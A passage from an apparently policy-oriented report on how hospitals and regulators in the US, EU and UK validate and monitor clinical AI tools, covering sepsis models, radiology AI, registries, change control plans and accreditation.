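They prefer voluntary monitoring partly because the FDA has said it has limited power to order studies after release under section 522 of the device law, and too few staff to expand them much. They also argue that expensive testing rules would widen the advantage of rich health systems. In their view, makers have good reason to take part because courts may hold them liable for errors that a doctor could not have foreseen.

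The weakness of this plan is that it defines an unpredictable device as one that gives different outputs for the same input. Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model was a fixed formula that always gave the same score for the same data, yet its accuracy varied widely between hospitals. The plan would probably not have covered this model, and rerunning Epic's original test at each interval would have produced the original result. The liability incentive is also weaker if nobody notices the failures.

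The argument for mandatory local validation is that performance varies between sites. Soliman cites a 2022 review in which 70 of 86 deep learning algorithms for medical images did worse on data from elsewhere, about a quarter of them substantially. No maker can test a tool at every hospital, so each hospital has to test it. However, the American College of Radiology says that radiology practices get no dedicated payment for this work. A rule that small hospitals cannot meet may also produce only paperwork. Free software does not remove the cost, since each site using the open-source Montreal platform still needs its own network connections and computer hardware with at least 48 GB of memory.

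Abulibdeh and colleagues would allow clearance first but want outcome trials before widespread use. Makers of new drugs must show benefit before sale, whereas computer-aided mammography spread widely before large studies found no clear gain. The researchers acknowledge that a vendor may have replaced the software by the time a trial ends, which is a serious practical problem.

The other objection is that patients could die because of the delay. The COMPOSER study estimated that the death rate among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points. If a tool at the example hospital worked as well, each month of delay would lead to about two more deaths. A month in silent mode still seems justified when nobody knows whether the tool works there, because a tool that nurses learn to ignore could make the next one harder to introduce. Waiting four years for a single-hospital trial would be much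 harder to justify.

Some vendors want lighter review in return for monitoring, as in the Harrison.ai petition that the FDA refused in April 2026. They argue that evidence from real patients is better than evidence from a test set, so makers should put their effort there. *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* adds that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, a fraction of what is routine in Europe and Asia. Review can explain only part of that gap, since Carey reports that the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through the 510(k) route in 2025. The FDA refused the petition partly because of the limits of monitoring after release, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

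The four positions conflict less than they seem to, because their requirements differ in cost. Review before sale costs a hospital nothing and catches weak algorithms. A test on past records and a month of silent mode are inexpensive enough to require of any hospital that can get help with the analysis. Randomized staged release is reasonable for hospital groups but not for a 50-bed hospital, which could rely on a group's result if the two have similar patients and staffing. Trials that measure deaths make most sense for widely used products, whose vendors have many customers that could take part.

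### Registries and small hospitals

Small hospitals cannot easily monitor sensitivity on their own, but they can pool their data. Twenty hospitals with 20 encounters a day each would together have 369 new sepsis cases in about a month, compared with 18 at a single hospital, and they could share the cost of one analyst.

Pooling works best for problems that affect every site, such as a faulty update, and is less useful for setting a local threshold. Averaging Michigan's and Emory's results for version 2 would have hidden the wide gap between the thresholds they needed. A registry should therefore report each site's results next to those of similar sites. A small hospital can measure its alert rate within days and its PPV within months. If either is far outside the range of its peers, the hospital has a reason to investigate long before it can measure its own sensitivity.

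The American College of Radiology already runs a registry of this kind, called Assess-AI. In its comments on the Harrison.ai petition, the college asked the FDA to let manufacturers sell exempted devices only to sites that had joined a national registry. It also asked for results by patient group and type of equipment, with public summaries. Manufacturers that did their own monitoring would have had to connect it to the registry or have it independently assessed. The FDA refused the petition, so the condition never took effect, but a hospital group could write it into its own contracts.

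Coleman and Pencina would leave participation voluntary. Their design keeps patient records inside each hospital and shares only totals, which removes one common reason for refusing. But hospitals with the fewest staff are the least likely to volunteer, and hospitals with poor results have a reason to stay out, so a voluntary registry would describe the better-run sites. The college's rule avoids this by making participation a condition of supply.

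The FDA has begun to pay for part of the groundwork. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that it had won an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Schabacker had said in November that ECRI was looking for US hospitals to help build the method, but did not give a timetable, the contract's value or the names of any hospitals. ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI. It is likely to miss failures that staff don't notice, which a registry of alerts and outcomes could find.

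### What the rules require now

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, US law authorises predetermined change control plans, the route for software updates that the FDA suggested to Harrison.ai. A plan sets out the planned changes, how each will be tested and their likely effect on safety. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises makers that a plan can bring improvements to market faster if they follow it exactly. The FDA's guidance on these plans, issued in December 2024 and again in August 2025, is not binding.

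*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made this way to Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a lung-scarring disease. Before release, the new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity on patients whose data the maker had not used for training, and do no worse than the old version in subgroups. This is a sound test of the algorithm, but it does not measure how many alerts each hospital will get. The newer version of Transpara would probably have passed such a test, although it gave lower scores to 35 cancers that the old version had rated highest.

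*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found these plans for only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%). For 72% of the plans, public documents covered all four elements the researchers looked for: the changes, the test methods, the likely effects and how the maker would notify users.

*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* examined 34 radiology devices with these plans and found no public summary that described continuous performance monitoring or the amount of drift that would trigger retraining. A hospital needs these details to set a stop rule. The full plans may contain them, and the hospital can ask for them before it signs.

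Even the number of plans is uncertain. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 among devices authorised in 2024, and the radiology review counted 22 cleared in 2025. Together that makes 50, more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found over three years, so the researchers must have counted differently. The radiology review had to resolve conflicts between the FDA's database and the agency's own summaries for nine of the 34 devices.

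The FDA does not generally require makers to monitor accuracy after release. Draft guidance from January 2025, quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, says manufacturers "should have" a plan to do so. The agency still intended to finish that guidance in April 2026, according to MedTech Dive. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The FDA (2026) is also asking for views on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI, which could eventually affect triage chatbots.

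European law places firmer duties on makers. The EU's medical device regulation requires them to run post-market surveillance, including clinical follow-up. The AI Act, whose duties for high-risk systems are still being phased in, lists emergency patient triage among the high-risk uses. It requires hospitals to monitor such systems, and to suspend them and inform the maker if they appear to pose a serious risk. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a substantial modification needs a new conformity assessment, the European equivalent of premarket review, unless the maker described the change in its first assessment. The Act does not specify how detailed that description must be, so a vague one might cover many changes.

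In Great Britain, regulations in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to run a surveillance system for their devices and report serious incidents within 15 days. In 2023, the UK regulator agreed on principles for change control plans with the FDA and Health Canada. These European and British duties help with drift and incidents, but none requires a hospital to run a tool in silent mode or keep a comparison group.

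The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, introduced an AI certification in 2026 designed for both large health systems and small rural clinics (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*). Hackensack Meridian Health received the first certification in August (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*). In December, the American College of Radiology launched a programme that will assess how radiology facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*).

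Certification programmes mostly judge a hospital's procedures, so a certified hospital could still run a poor tool. They would be more useful if inspectors asked for evidence about each tool, such as its silent-mode results, the limit on alerts that the department set in advance, and the name of the person on duty who can switch it off.
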